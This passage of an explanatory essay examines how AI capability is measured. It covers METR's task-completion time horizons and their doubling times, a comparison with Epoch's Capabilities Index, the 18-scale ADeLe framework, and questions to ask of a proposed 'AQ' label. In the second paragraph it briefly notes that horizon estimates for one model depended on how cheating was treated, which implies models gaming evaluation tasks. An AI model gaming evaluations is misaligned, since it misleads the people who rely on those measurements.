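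The formula is the one used in item response theory, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. It therefore treats the horizon as a single ability that causes success on every task. But METR assumed this structure to fit the curve, and its tasks include no separate tests of knowledge that could show it to be wrong. The 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use, which would make the horizon a summary of several improvements.

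A revised version of the paper estimated a time horizon of around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later gave an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied about 24-fold depending on how it treated cheating.

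The doubling time also depends on the start date. In the original paper, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives METR's more recent doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards, based on METR's January 2026 update.

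Growing the horizon from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours would take 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the oldest rate and 12 months at the fastest. Both forecasts are for software-like tasks with clear scoring, so they don't predict what an agent will do in a negotiation.

### Has the horizon moved differently from general capability?

If acting were separate from general ability, METR's horizon might have grown faster or slower than the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the difference between their graphs comes from the units. The index rises in nearly a straight line, while the horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours. Suppose three models released a year apart have index scores of 130, 140 and 150 and horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. Those horizons also make a steep curve, but each 10-point rise in the index corresponds to two doublings of the horizon.

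Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the index with the logarithm of the horizon, which removes this effect. It also included a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

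The mathematics index accelerated along with the horizon even though it consists of questions, while WeirdML, which involves writing working code, did not. So the difference between knowing and acting doesn't explain which measures accelerated. Epoch points out that programming and mathematics are easy to check automatically, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, while WeirdML's restricted setting (five attempts and no outside tools) has had less attention. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change there would be hard to detect.

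One remaining difference is in the acceleration, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts at 90 percent for the index, from April 2024, and 40 percent for the horizon, from October 2024. These percentages depend on how each scale spaces the models, so the gap does not by itself show that acting lagged behind. The index's spacing comes from the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), while the spacing on METR's scale comes from human working time. The essay *General capability* shows that this choice matters a lot, because measuring capability in plain hours would make the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 larger than all the progress before it.

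The data can't settle the question. The index includes agentic benchmarks, so the two measures overlap, and the horizon becomes unreliable for the strongest models. The index is also imprecise, since Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. Models with equal index scores but persistently different horizons would be better evidence of a separate ability than any pair of trend lines.

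### Eighteen scales in place of three labels

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues; preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) introduced a finer alternative called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). ADeLe describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, metacognition and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

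Each scale has written criteria, with examples, for levels from 0 to 5 and above. A story about a mistaken belief, like the one about Maxi's chocolate, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers compared a language model's ratings with people's, then used the model to apply the criteria to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and attribute it to the second ability. If that ability rose to 4, the model would have about an even chance, and a further rise would make success likely. The label "low AQ" can't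 be used to make such a prediction, because nobody has defined what level of AQ a task requires.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to predict its success on individual questions from the questions' demand levels. They compared it with programs that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and with language models fine-tuned to do the same. The demand levels gave better predictions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes the results a little more cautiously, as similar or better overall and significantly more robust on unfamiliar material.

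The profiles also show that "IQ" combines different abilities. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while scores for reasoning and for understanding other minds were higher in models that reason at length.

ADeLe doesn't yet cover action over many steps. Its first version contains only text questions, without tools or an environment, and has no scale for agentic ability. The closest scale is Volume, which measures how long a competent person would need to complete a task. The time generally grows tenfold with each level, and level 5 means at least 16 hours. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found that the best models' Volume scores rose linearly over time, which is consistent with the exponential growth in METR's time horizon.

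But Zhou and colleagues class Volume as "extraneous" because length can make a task harder without requiring a higher level of any ability, as in the 20-step task described earlier. So METR's main measure of progress is close to something that ADeLe separates from ability. Neither scale separately measures the skill of noticing an unannounced change halfway through a task.

The profiles have other weaknesses. No question is rated above level 5, so the scores of the strongest models are extrapolations. The 21 models with published profiles include no Claude models, so the profiles can't be used to check the Claude models' unusual results as agents. A model with uneven knowledge can also get a misleading score. If it fails a question that needs level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology because it knows no biology, the failure counts against its mathematics score.

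Researchers could still use the method to test AQ by rating agentic tasks on the existing 18 scales and on a new one for how often the situation changes without warning. If the new scale improved predictions for unfamiliar tasks, it would belong with the others. Otherwise, the existing abilities would be enough to explain success on those tasks.

### Questions to ask about a new label

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and produced a checklist for benchmark developers. Someone who only wants to judge a label such as "AQ" can start with a few questions.

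- Does the label name a cause or a total? If it names a cause, which scores should rise when someone improves it, and by how much?
- What theory connects it to other abilities? *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that claims about hidden capabilities need such a theory, and a justification for believing it.
- Which parts of the ability do the tests leave out? A test of "action" that covers only software leaves out most errands.
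- What else can raise the score? Familiarity with bank policies or a harness with better memory can look like skill at acting.
- If the label names a total, who chose the weights, and would another reasonable choice change the ranking?
- Can someone say how much of the ability a task requires before any model attempts it? In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that without demands or difficulties, a score only summarises performance.
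- Does a score keep its meaning when new tests and models arrive?
- What does the label predict that existing measures don't, and what result would persuade its supporters to give it up?
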